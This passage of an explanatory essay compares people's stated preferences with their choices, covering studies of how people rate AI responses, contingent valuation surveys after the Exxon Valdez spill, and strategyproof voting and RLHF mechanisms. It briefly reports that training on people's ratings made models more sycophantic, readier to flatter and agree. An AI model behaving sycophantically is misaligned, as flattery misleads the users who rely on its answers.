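Here β is the weight an attribute has for someone who gives it average priority, and γ is how much that weight rises as the person's priority for it rises. If people's priorities were unrelated to their ratings, γ would be 0.

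To estimate γ, the researchers needed to know how safe or creative each response was. They tried three measures, with these average results across the seven attributes:

| Measure of the attribute | How it worked for safety | Average γ, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature | Counted phrases expressing caution | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features combined | Weighted them by how well they predicted participants' judgements of safety | 0.33 |
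| Other people's perceptions | Averaged other participants' safety judgements of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence about whether people know what they want, because most of the single features were poor measures. For instance, participants didn't find responses with more cautious phrases safer. The measure in the last row could reflect general quality, because it describes a whole model rather than a particular response, and people who thought a model good in one respect tended to think it good in all. If general quality explained the result, it shouldn't matter which attribute the researchers matched with which priority. But when they deliberately mismatched them, the average γ fell from 0.93 (in a version using only this measure) to −0.06. So people who said they cared about safety did seem to favour models that others found safe.

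Even so, 0.85 points is small on a 100-point scale. Length, which the survey didn't include, mattered much more. A response one standard deviation longer than the competing responses got 5.56 more points.

Some participants mentioned length in their written comments. The weight participants gave to length was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how often they asked for shorter answers. This held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't simply describing the ratings they had just given. The link may be stronger than measured, since the researchers' rules for finding such requests missed about four in five.

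People's relative priorities didn't detectably predict how much weight they gave to length. One likely reason is that longer answers seemed more factual, so someone could sincerely ask for facts and end up rewarding length. The reasons participants gave for choosing a response fit this explanation, because they closely matched how helpful or factual people thought the response was and hardly matched its measurable features. As in the laboratory work on self-insight, people could say what they liked about something without knowing what had given them that impression.

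None of this personal information improved prediction much. A model that ignored who was rating put 65.8 per cent of response pairs in the right order. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding their comments from other conversations, including requests about length, raised it by 0.13 percentage points. A better statistical model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

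But people's own past ratings hardly helped either. Learning how much weight each person gave to each text feature lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. The researchers found that people differ in these weights, but half of the participants had no more than six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations were almost unrelated to those from the other half. With so little data, the comparison can't show that past ratings predict people's choices better than their stated priorities do.

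### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and showed them the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI model should behave. Of these participants, 92 per cent agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. That may overstate how stable the preferences were, since people in the Swedish park defended even answers they had never given. However, the PRISM-X participants could edit their descriptions, and fewer than half did, mostly making small changes.

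The participants then talked to four models without knowing which was which. These are the percentages of trials in which each model gave the opening response they liked best:

| Model | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's earlier ratings and adapted to the participant's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's earlier ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Prompted with information about the participant | 17.7% |

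Describing people to a model in words therefore seems to have been worse than telling it nothing. However, some participants' prompts contained only demographic details such as age and employment, while the others also included a summary that an AI model had written from the participant's statements, conversations and ratings. Prompts with summaries received an average rating of 59 out of 100, compared with 52 for demographics alone. No prompt contained only what the participant had asked for, so the experiment didn't test people's own instructions.

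Participants here also favored longer opening responses, with each additional 100 characters multiplying the odds that they would choose one by 1.57. The prompted models gave the shortest answers, and once the researchers adjusted for length, these models no longer ranked reliably below the generic one. Adapting the model to each participant's own ratings raised its score by only 1.46 points out of 100 compared with training it on all participants' ratings.

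Participants preferred methods that ask people what they want, rating their acceptability at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics and chat history. A developer might have reason to ask people even if inferring their preferences gave slightly better predictions.

### Readers and email writers

The largest reported advantage for choices over stated tastes comes from *LiteraryTaste*, by Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 60 readers about their habits and tastes, then had each of them choose between 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 per cent accuracy. The best methods that used stated tastes were 61 to 63 per cent accurate.

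Much of this gap may come from how the researchers scored the model. They tested it after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. If they did this separately for every set of ten test pairs, luck would have raised the score considerably. Someone who guessed at random on ten pairs, and did so ten times, would get a best score of about 74 per cent on average. Successive versions of one model aren't independent, so the real effect must be smaller. A fairer comparison would use methods whose results weren't selected this way. A simple statistical model trained on a reader's own choices scored about 62 per cent, and a language model given only the reader's survey answers and demographics scored 61.

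The survey also didn't match the task well. Readers said how much they valued things like a gripping plot, but the extracts were only 150 words long. Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may not have covered enough of what guided people's choices.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, but on weaker evidence. Fifty people were given pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one in each pair they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but the effort of writing the email had predicted their choices and urgency had not. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7 per cent of choices, and one based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3 per cent.

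The researchers call this a "complete preference inversion." But people had ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, and the rule turned that small difference into weights of 40 and 30 per cent. The second rule also had an advantage because the researchers derived it from the same choices it then had to predict.

### Why prediction can't settle the dispute

Like the researchers who studied self-insight, all of these researchers scored statements against people's choices or ratings, so when a statement conflicted with a choice or rating, the statement counted as wrong. Suppose the gamer wants to stop at eleven every night but always plays on at weekends. "I want to stop at eleven" would describe exactly what she wants, but it would predict her behaviour on only five nights out of seven. An agent that had seen her record could predict all seven and would get a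 higher score. If it acted on what it had learned, it would leave the router on at weekends, even though she wants to stop at eleven on those nights too.

Someone who believes that statements should override choices expects statements to predict choices poorly wherever people choose badly. So the experiments can't count against premise 5, the claim that when a statement and a choice conflict, the choice is the mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when a person's statements and choices diverge, for instance because she gives too much weight to the present, her true preferences may be unclear.

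The experiments are better evidence about premise 3, especially where there is little doubt about what people want. In Ellis and Huang's easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better than the other, for example because it offered larger prizes at the same odds. The agent given people's choices predicted 99 per cent of the choices in these pairs correctly, and the agent given their prompts predicted 95 per cent. Few people would want the worse lottery, so at least some of the prompts must have misled the agent.

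Ratings of AI responses are a more doubtful standard. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. Participants gave responses 2.25 more points for each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale, with length held constant. If someone wrote that she wanted an AI model to challenge her and then gave high marks to flattery, her statement would count as inaccurate under the usual method, though she might say that the flattery had swayed her ratings.

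Because ratings are also stated preferences, the PRISM analyses mostly compare general statements with statements about particular cases. Their results don't show that behaviour is more informative than speech. When Kirk and colleagues looked at behaviour, such as which model people spoke to first, it agreed with people's explicit judgements about the best of the four models only 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random picks. A developer who decided to rely on choices would therefore still need to decide which kind to use.

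### What an independent test would need

To show whether statements or choices are the better guide, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from either. They could assign people values, as in the mushroom experiment, and then add something that distorts their choices, such as time pressure or a tempting default. If researchers could infer the assigned values more accurately from people's instructions than from their choices, statements would be the better guide in that test. But the test would apply only to values that people had just read, and the gamer has to work out her own.

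To study people's own values, researchers could have an assistant follow each person's instructions in some weeks and act on that person's past choices in others, in random order and without saying which was which. Afterwards, people would say which arrangement they wanted to keep. Their verdict would draw on experience of both and would be separate from the evidence the assistant used, but it would still be a report. The gamer might give one verdict on a Sunday afternoon and another in the middle of a match, so the researchers would have to make a normative assumption beforehand about which one to count.

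*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* proposes an experiment that would test stated preferences more fairly. People would state both general priorities and specific preferences about the same qualities before rating anything. Researchers would vary those qualities deliberately and collect many more judgements from each person. This would help them tell a badly expressed preference from a badly measured one, though they would still be judging statements against ratings.

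## Stated willingness to pay and what people really pay

The gamer tells her friend, "I'd pay five pounds a month for an app that made me stop." Premise 4 of the argument for the override claim is that she means this as a true report. She probably isn't lying, but no such app exists, so she will never have to pay and has little reason to check whether she really would.

Economists have argued for decades about what people say they would pay, because governments use these answers to value things that nobody sells. In this method, called *contingent valuation*, researchers describe a change that hasn't happened and ask people what they would pay for it. The most familiar objection is *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real.

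### How a survey arrives at a price

Researchers first describe a change, such as a programme to prevent oil spills. They then name a *payment vehicle*, the way people would pay, usually a tax or a utility bill. Finally, they give each person a randomly assigned price and ask for a yes or a no.

Suppose a council wants to know how much a town's 50,000 households value the restoration of a marsh. It tells a sample of them that the work would require a one-off tax, and asks a quarter of the sample about each of four amounts:

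| Tax per household | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
| £10 | 70% |
| £20 | 50% |
| £40 | 30% |
| £80 | 10% |

Half the households would pay £20, so that is the median. The mean is harder to find, because the answers show only that a household's value lies between two prices. For example, 20 per cent would pay £10 but not £20. A cautious analyst counts all of these at £10, and counts everyone who refused £10 at nothing:

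mean ≥ (0.2 × £10) + (0.2 × £20) + (0.2 × £40) + (0.1 × £80) = £22

A mean of £22 across 50,000 households comes to £1.1 million. The 10 per cent willing to pay the most account for £8 of the £22 because they are counted at £80 each, but the council knows only that they would pay at least that much. If they would pay £500 on average, the mean would be at least £64. Analysts who make different guesses about the top of the range can therefore get very different totals from the same answers.

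A few insincere answers can also inflate the estimate. Suppose one household in twenty says yes to any price but would pay nothing. If those households had answered no, the four percentages would be 65, 45, 25 and 5, and the cautious estimate would fall from £22 to £18.

### The Exxon Valdez and the argument it started

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Fishermen and hotel owners could show their losses in their accounts. One later estimate of the value of lost recreation in the Sound was about $4 million. People who would never visit Alaska may also have cared about its coast, and economists call what such people lose *passive-use value*. A federal appeals court ruled in 1989 that public authorities could claim compensation for its loss if they could measure it reliably.

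The state of Alaska paid for a survey to do that. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992), in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion, or roughly $30 per household, to avoid a similar spill. According to Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, the state shared the results with Exxon, and the two sides then settled for about $3 billion, including about $1 billion for damage to natural resources. The final report is dated November 1992, a year after the settlement, so Exxon can only have seen earlier results. It is hard to tell how much they influenced the sum.

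Exxon had sponsored its own research, which concluded that the method was unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the rules for future claims, so it appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel included Howard Schuman, who had repeated the experiments on "forbid" and "allow." His co-author on those experiments, Stanley Presser, had worked on the Alaskan survey.

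Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found many of the criticisms compelling but rejected the claim that the answers contain no useful information. Their main recommendations to researchers were to:

- interview people face to face if possible, and not by post;
- ask what people would pay to prevent a future spill, not what compensation they would want for a past one;
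- put the question as a vote on a stated price, with the option of not answering;
- remind people of similar places that are undamaged and of other things they could do with the money;
- ask people why they voted as they did;
- choose the design that gives the lower figure when in doubt.

The panel also put the burden of proof on the researchers, who should show that people understood the task and that their answers depended on the scale of the damage. It thought that surveys meeting these standards could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process," in which lawyers could argue about whether the figure was too high.

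Few economists on either side changed their views much. In a 1994 article subtitled "Is Some Number Better than No Number?", Diamond and the economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) wrote that they knew of no survey that had passed the consistency tests they considered essential. Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaskan survey, defended the method the same year in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*. Defenders said the surveys that failed were badly made.

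In 2012 the same journal returned to the dispute. In a paper subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless," Hausman wrote that in 1994 he had been dubious about the method while Diamond had thought it hopeless, and that Diamond had been right. He complained that defenders blame each failure on poor practice rather than on the method, and he wanted policymakers to give the surveys "zero weight." Carson replied in the same issue that researchers had either answered the serious objections or shown that the objections applied equally to what people do in markets. The two men had ties to opposite sides of the original case. Carson had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment, and Hausman had edited the book from Exxon's conference.

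By then an even larger spill had occurred, after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. A team that included Carson and Hanemann surveyed Americans for NOAA and the Gulf's other public trustees. Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*, valued the prevention of similar damage at $17.2 billion, or about $150 per household. They reported that respondents had found the prevention programme plausible and the explanations clear. These findings address one of the panel's worries, but they can't show that households would have paid the $150. They also wouldn't satisfy Hausman, who had already said he wouldn't reconsider until such surveys routinely passed a stricter test of consistency.

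### Do people overstate what they would pay?

Researchers can test for hypothetical bias by using something people can really pay for. Arrow and colleagues describe a study of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. One group said whether they would contribute to keeping the rivers flowing, and another group could give money on the spot. Significantly more people said they would give than actually gave, but the amounts were about the same among those who offered or gave anything. Discounting every offer by the same percentage would therefore reduce amounts that were about right, while still counting people who would have given nothing.

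Reviews of such experiments agree that people usually overstate what they would pay, but give very different impressions of how much. List and Gallet (2001) found that hypothetical values were about three times the real ones on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found a mean ratio of about 2.6, but a median of only 1.35.

Means and medians differ this much because a few experiments have very large ratios. If five experiments give ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8, the median is 1.35 and the mean is 2.63, which is higher than four of the five. Large ratios often arise when the real payments are tiny. People who say they would pay £2 and then pay 20p have a ratio of 10 but have overstated by only £1.80, while people who say £135 and pay £100 have a ratio of 1.35 but have overstated by £35.

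The median therefore describes a typical experiment better, but it doesn't provide a correction for any particular survey. If people in one survey state three times what they would really pay, dividing their answers by 1.35 still leaves an estimate more than twice the true amount. The NOAA panel also doubted that any automatic correction was possible.

Carson questions whether these experiments are relevant. Experimenters often tell the hypothetical group repeatedly that their answers will have no effect, whereas people who answer a good survey believe the government might act on their answers. He also sets aside comparisons with voluntary donations, because someone who wants a project to happen has a reason to promise money and then let others pay.

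He prefers comparisons with what people do in ordinary life. For example, researchers can estimate the value of a fishing site from the time and money anglers spend to reach it. In 83 studies with 616 such comparisons, Carson and several co-authors found that the survey estimate was on average 0.89 times the estimate from behaviour, with a median of 0.75, so if anything people understated their willingness to pay.

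This is good evidence against the idea that surveys always exaggerate. But researchers also have to make assumptions to turn a fishing trip into a sum of money, so the two estimates could agree and both be wrong. Carson acknowledges that published ratios cluster around two values, one close to 1 and one very large, which suggests that economists publish the results they expected. More importantly, the studies cover places that people visit and amenities that raise the price of their homes, so they can't show that people are equally accurate about a coast they will never see.

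American researchers have compared surveys with actual votes on nearly the same proposals, and the two matched well. These comparisons are more relevant because voters also had to decide whether to impose a cost on themselves and everyone else, often for the sake of the environment, but there have been few of them.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Hausman's more serious charge is *scope insensitivity*, meaning that people offer about the same amount however much they would get for it. In the best-known example, Desvousges and colleagues asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay for measures to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds filled with waste oil. One group read that the measures would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The three groups offered about the same amount on average.

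If a household valued each bird, it should pay more to save a hundred times as many, though not necessarily a hundred times more, since people may care less about each additional bird. But the NOAA panel found it hard to believe that people care a good deal about the first 2,000 birds and not at all about the next 198,000. One explanation is that people stated a sum to express their approval of protecting birds, and would have stated the same sum for any number.

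Carson replies that the researchers had also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%," "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, and that many ecologists would have seen little difference between those percentages either. When Hanemann repeated the study in the same mall with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

Whether that answers the charge depends on what people cared about. Someone worried about the survival of the species could reasonably treat 0.02 per cent and 2 per cent as much the same, but someone distressed by birds dying in oil should not, since a hundred times as many would suffer. Hanemann's result shows that people respond to large enough differences in percentages, but not that they respond to the number of birds.

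By 1997 Carson had found 30 other surveys in which people offered significantly more for the larger good. In two careful ones, about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people offered almost twice as much for the larger programme. So scope insensitivity isn't inevitable. But a statistically significant difference can still be much too small, and economists have no agreed way to say how large it should be. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) disagreed with the critics they were answering about what the NOAA panel had meant by an inadequate response.

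Diamond and Hausman's *adding-up test* avoids this difficulty because it says exactly what the answer should be. Suppose one group would pay £2 for a coffee. A second group has already got a coffee and would pay £1 more for a doughnut. A third group should then pay £3 for both:

value of A + value of B to someone who already has A = value of A and B together

Strictly, the test requires that the second group has also paid for the coffee, so that they have less money left. In one survey, answers passed the test when the researchers divided an environmental programme into two parts but failed when they divided it into three, and answers in a later survey with four parts failed too. Hausman predicted that people would offer as much to save Prince William Sound as to save both it and an imaginary "Prince Andrew Sound." He hadn't run that survey, but his prediction fits the failures.

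The test is hard to run fairly because, to value the second part of a programme, people have to imagine that they have already received and paid for the first. People spending real money don't reliably pass the test either. When Bateman and colleagues (1997) sold students coffee and pizza, the students failed three of the four tests.

### Paying and being paid

Hausman's remaining criticism is about the gap between *willingness to pay* for something and *willingness to accept* money for giving it up. In a 1970s survey, American duck and goose hunters said they would pay an average of $247 more before giving up a season's hunting, but would want $1,044 to give up their right to hunt. Critics say the two figures should be close if each hunter had one value for the season.

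Economists have offered several explanations for why people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. One is that people's means limit what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two amounts can differ greatly, even for a perfectly rational person, if money can't buy a close substitute for what she would lose. Another explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

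The gap also appears when the money is real. Knetsch and Sinden (1984) gave some people lottery tickets and offered to buy them back for $2, while asking others to pay $2 to keep theirs. Half of the second group paid, which suggests about half valued a ticket at $2 or more. But 76 per cent of the first group refused to sell. In a review of about 200 comparisons, Horowitz and McConnell (2002) found that people typically asked for 2.6 times what they would pay, and that the ratio was similar for real and hypothetical transactions.

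So it would be a mistake to blame the gap on surveys, but researchers still have to choose which question to ask. The NOAA panel said that the right measure for an oil spill is the compensation people would accept, since the spill took something from them. But it recommended asking what they would pay, because that gives the lower figure. If the compensation people would accept for a coastline is anything like 2.6 times what they would pay, this cautious choice more than halves the damages. A court can't use people's answers to decide whether to treat an unspoiled coast as something the public already owns or would have to buy.

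The form of the question affects both what people say they would pay and what they really pay. In one study of river flows in the Grand Canyon, people's answers implied an average value of $91 when they voted on a stated price and $32 when they had to name an amount. Champ and Bishop (2006) found a similar difference when they asked people for actual donations towards wind power. People gave $86 on average when they could only accept or refuse a stated amount, and $36 when they picked from a list of amounts.

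Carson defends surveys with such parallels, which suggest that people answer questions much as they buy things. The parallels do show that it is unfair to demand more consistency from statements than from purchases. But they don't answer Hausman's deeper complaint, that people have no settled value for the coast and are "inventing their answers on the fly." If people also make up the value of a lottery ticket on the spot, then premise 1 fails for tickets as well as coastlines, and it is less impressive when a survey matches what people would really pay.

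### Warnings, certainty and oaths

Researchers have tried to reduce hypothetical bias by warning people about it. Cummings and Taylor (1999) read people a script which explained that others tend to say yes more often when they don't have to pay, and asked them to vote as if they would really have to pay. Their votes closely matched those of people whose money was at stake. List (2001) found that a similar warning worked on ordinary sports card collectors but not on experienced dealers. The warning also tells people which way to change their answers, so it may lower some answers that were already accurate.

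Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are. Champ and colleagues (1997) asked whether people would donate money to remove roads near the rim of the Grand Canyon, then asked those who said yes to rate their certainty from 1 to 10. When the researchers counted only the most certain yes answers, the result was close to what people gave when asked for real donations. Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) offered people with diabetes a course of help from a pharmacist. The bias disappeared when the researchers counted only people who were "definitely sure" they would buy it, while a warning made no clear difference.

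It is hard to know which cut-off to use with this method. Researchers can see that "definitely sure" is the right cut-off for the pharmacist's help because they also sold that help, but they would have to assume that the same cut-off is right for the Alaskan coast.

Jacquemet and colleagues (2013) instead asked people to swear an oath to answer honestly before an auction. Those who swore bid more sincerely, including when the experimenters had told them what the prize was worth and so knew the correct bid. An oath addresses premise 4 more directly than the other remedies do. It gives the gamer a reason to think before she says "five pounds a month," but it can't help if she thinks hard, answers sincerely and is still wrong about what she would pay.

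### Answers that might count

The remedy that Carson considers most important is to make the question *consequential*, which means that people believe their answers may affect what happens. Carson and Groves set out the theory in 2007. Suppose the gamer lives in the town with the marsh, values its restoration at v, and has to vote on a tax of t. Let p be the probability that her answer decides the matter. Compared with voting no, voting yes changes her expected position by

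p × (v − t)

If v is £15 and t is £20, a yes vote costs her an expected £5 × p, so she should vote no. If v is £25, she should vote yes. The better answer for her is the same for any p above zero. If p is zero, both answers have the same result and the theory makes no prediction, which is why Carson dismisses experiments whose participants know their answers are purely hypothetical.

The argument also requires the tax to be compulsory, or she could vote yes and then refuse to pay. She must also see a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that won't affect later ones, or she might refuse a fair price in the hope of a lower one. The gamer's remark about the app meets neither condition. If a developer asks whether she would pay five pounds a month, she does best to say yes if there is any chance she will want the app, because she can decide later not to buy it.

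Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested the theory by having people at a sports-card show vote on a proposal that would cost them money, and varying the chance that the vote would be binding. People voted in much the same way unless that chance was zero. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) describes this approach as an emerging paradigm in research on hypothetical bias.

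But the incentive may be extremely weak. Suppose the gamer values the marsh at £15, the tax is £20 and there is one chance in 10,000 that her answer is decisive. A false yes costs her a twentieth of a penny on average. Even slight awkwardness about telling a friendly interviewer that she won't pay to save a marsh could easily outweigh that cost. At a card show, a voter is one of a small group and can expect to pay within minutes, so the result may not carry over to a national survey.

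Voters in a real referendum also have very little chance of deciding the outcome, and we usually take their votes seriously. This is a fair defence of the surveys, but it relies on people having a motive other than influencing the outcome, such as a sense of duty. Researchers can encourage such a motive by making the survey feel like a real vote. The NOAA panel suggested testing whether people answer differently when they put their vote in a sealed box.

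Researchers often check consequentiality by asking people after a survey whether they thought it would influence the government. But people who want the marsh restored may be more inclined to believe that the council is listening, so if believers offer more money than sceptics, their belief may not be the cause.

### Goods that nobody buys

Looking only at what people spend would miss some of what they value. Someone in Ohio who cares about the Alaskan coast may never do anything that shows it. She can't buy a clean coast, and she pays nothing extra to enjoy knowing that it exists. The NOAA panel said that such values leave no "behavioral trails." She might give to a conservation charity, but she might also leave that to others, since the coast will be just as clean if they pay. Votes provide little evidence either, because Americans never vote on such matters nationally and seldom do so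 in their own states.

A court that considers only behaviour will therefore value her loss at nothing. Carson thinks that is almost certainly wrong, and so a worse mistake than relying on an imperfect survey.

Hausman answers that having no number is different from having a number of zero. He says experts could work out what it would cost to restore the environment, or Congress could decide how much protection is worth paying for, as it would have to even with a survey. Carson objects that the experts' method measures habitat, not what the public has lost. Taken to an extreme, it would let a company destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay if it restored enough prairie in Nebraska.

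Hausman is right that a legislature can protect a coast without putting a price on it. But its members would still need to find out how much the public cares, mostly from letters, opinion polls and campaigners. Those are stated preferences too, usually from people who haven't had to consider the cost.

The panel suggested a more modest use of surveys. Market researchers had found that people's answers are better at predicting which of two products will sell more than how many of either will sell. The government could therefore settle on values for a few standard spills, using any method it liked, and then ask people whether a new spill was worse than one of these and by how much. People would only have to compare one loss with another, and the government would do the difficult conversion of losses into dollars once, in public.

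In these cases there are no choices for people's statements to conflict with, so nobody has to decide whether the statements should override them. The gamer's app is different because her friend could write it and charge her five pounds a month. If she paid, he would know that she had meant what she said. If she cancelled at midnight, in the middle of a match, he would learn what she really pays, but he still wouldn't know whether she wanted to stop playing.

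## Misreporting to steer the outcome

Suppose the gamer's friend wrote the app and asks what it is worth to her so that he can set the price. She knows it is worth five pounds a month, but saying two would get her a lower price. Premises 1 to 3 of the argument for the override claim hold here, but premise 4 fails because she doesn't mean her answer as a true report. Unlike the cooperative speakers in the mushroom experiment, she gains if her listener is misled.

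A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting, whatever other people report. This is the strictest form of incentive compatibility.

### Five people and one setting

Suppose the gamer and four teammates share an AI coach and have to agree how harshly it should criticise them, from 0 to 10. The teammates' ideal settings are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the gamer's is 6. If everyone answers honestly and the coach uses the mean, the setting is 4. If the gamer says 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8, which is closer to what she wants. If the coach uses the median (the middle report), the setting is 4 whether she says 6 or 10. She could change the median only by reporting less than 4, which would lower it further from her ideal.

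*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with the idea of a menu. A person's menu is the set of results she can bring about, given what everyone else reports. A strategyproof procedure always gives an honest person her favourite result on her menu. If the other four people report 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gamer can move the median anywhere from 3 to 4, and honestly reporting 6 gets her 4. She can move the mean anywhere from 2.8 to 4.8, but honestly reporting 6 gets her only 4, so she has to lie to get 4.8, the best result on her menu.

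Her teammates can exaggerate too. If all five understand how the mean works, they end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, because the one who wants 4 has to say 0 to keep the result there. The coach still settles on 4, but anyone who read the reports would think the team was bitterly divided. The median gives the gamer no reason to say 10, but it doesn't penalise her for saying it. Her lie wouldn't change the setting, but it could still mislead a researcher who wanted to know what she values.

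### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategyproof if no one can ever get a better result by misreporting her ranking of the options. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such rules are rare. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, and people may rank them in any order, the rule is strategyproof only if one person always gets her way.

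Suppose nine people vote on an AI model's tone, and ties go to warm. Four vote for warm and four for blunt. The ninth voter likes plain best and warm least. If she votes for plain, warm wins the tie, so she does better to vote for blunt. The theorem doesn't imply that such opportunities are common or that people will take them. She can use this one only if she has a good idea of how the others will vote.

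A method can avoid the theorem's result when one of the theorem's conditions doesn't hold. In a majority vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting against her favourite. The median avoids the result only if people's preferences are restricted to *single-peaked* ones, meaning that each person has one ideal setting and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. If the gamer liked 6 best but found 4 more irritating than 3, her preferences wouldn't be single-peaked, and she could get 3 instead of 4 by reporting 3.

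Payments can also discourage misreporting. Suppose three flatmates are deciding whether to switch their router off at eleven. Keeping it on is worth £5 to one flatmate, a gamer, and switching it off is worth £4 to each of the other two. Switching it off should win by £8 to £5, but the gamer can change the result by claiming that keeping it on is worth £9 to her. To prevent this, the flatmates can agree that anyone whose answer changes the result pays what the others lose by it. The gamer would then owe £8 for something worth £5 to her. However, a £5 payment may be trivial for one flatmate and painful for another.

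*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) reaches a similar result for AI training. When groups report their preferences to a developer who maximises their total welfare and charges nothing, a group can usually gain by misreporting. A group that values all outputs equally is an exception, because it has nothing to gain.

### Annotators who know how developers use their answers

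*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the annotators in RLHF as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that standard RLHF can amount to a Borda count when annotators differ in ways the system doesn't record. In a Borda count, a response gets a point for each rival it beats in each annotator's ranking.

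Suppose three annotators rank response A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, A second and C third. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, A wins by 8 points to 7. But if the two who prefer B falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 points and B wins. The developer would also be misled about how C compares with A.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the finished model. Each annotator values a response by adding up its features, weighted by how much she cares about them. She answers a fixed set of comparisons with the random errors of the Boltzmann model, using either her real weights or false ones. The developer wants the model that gives annotators the highest average value.

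In one of their examples, two annotators judge two responses on two features, which we can call detail and humour. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about humour.

| | Detail | Humour | True total value | Apparent total if the first annotator lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Response B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the developer chooses A. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her, so the developer chooses B. She gains 1/4 and the other annotator loses 1/2. Her lie would be hard to catch, because she tells the truth about detail, the only feature she cares about.

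Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can do far more damage than this. In the worst case for one existing method, she can reduce the average value almost to zero even though a very good model was available.

They also prove that preventing such lies can lead to a model that annotators value much less on average. With k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one under which nobody can gain by lying, will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof treats training as a vote and uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result. One strategyproof method is to always follow the same annotator. Suppose there are five annotators, and the one being followed values the first model at 1 and the second at 0.99, while the other four value the first at 0 and the second at 1. She will choose the first, for a total value of 1 instead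 of 4.99.

To do better, the researchers accept a small incentive to lie and assume that a developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. This assumption rules out the example above, where the only way to get more detail was to give up humour. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates within those margins.

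Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method has these guarantees:

- Gain from lying: at most κ√(d/n)
- Shortfall from the best model: at most √(d/k) + κ* k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. κ measures how well those comparisons cover everything the model could do, and κ* measures how well they cover what the best model would do. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit on what an annotator can gain by lying. Adding annotators reduces the first part of the shortfall but increases the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second part, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

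The first part of the shortfall exists because the median only approximates the mean. It shrinks if the two converge as more annotators are added, which presumably requires preferences to be fairly balanced around the average. If most people mildly like jokes and a few hate them, the median and mean will stay different however many annotators there are.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They show that holding a separate vote on each question the model will face can make the system strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting her preferences. Each person says only which answer she prefers, so she can't exaggerate how much she prefers it. The developer could also pick a person at random for each question and use her answer. A single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery,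 because its own answers vary.

Both procedures ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose nine people slightly prefer that a model joke about illness, which is worth 1 to each of them, and a tenth person would lose 50. The model should not joke, but choosing a person at random will make it joke nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses from random choice can be arbitrarily large relative to the best possible result.

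The researchers then calculated the welfare loss using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses. Choosing people at random lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because these data didn't contain the extreme disagreements needed for the worst case. But the researchers assumed the choices were honest, so they measured how much welfare the rule would lose, not how much lying it would prevent.

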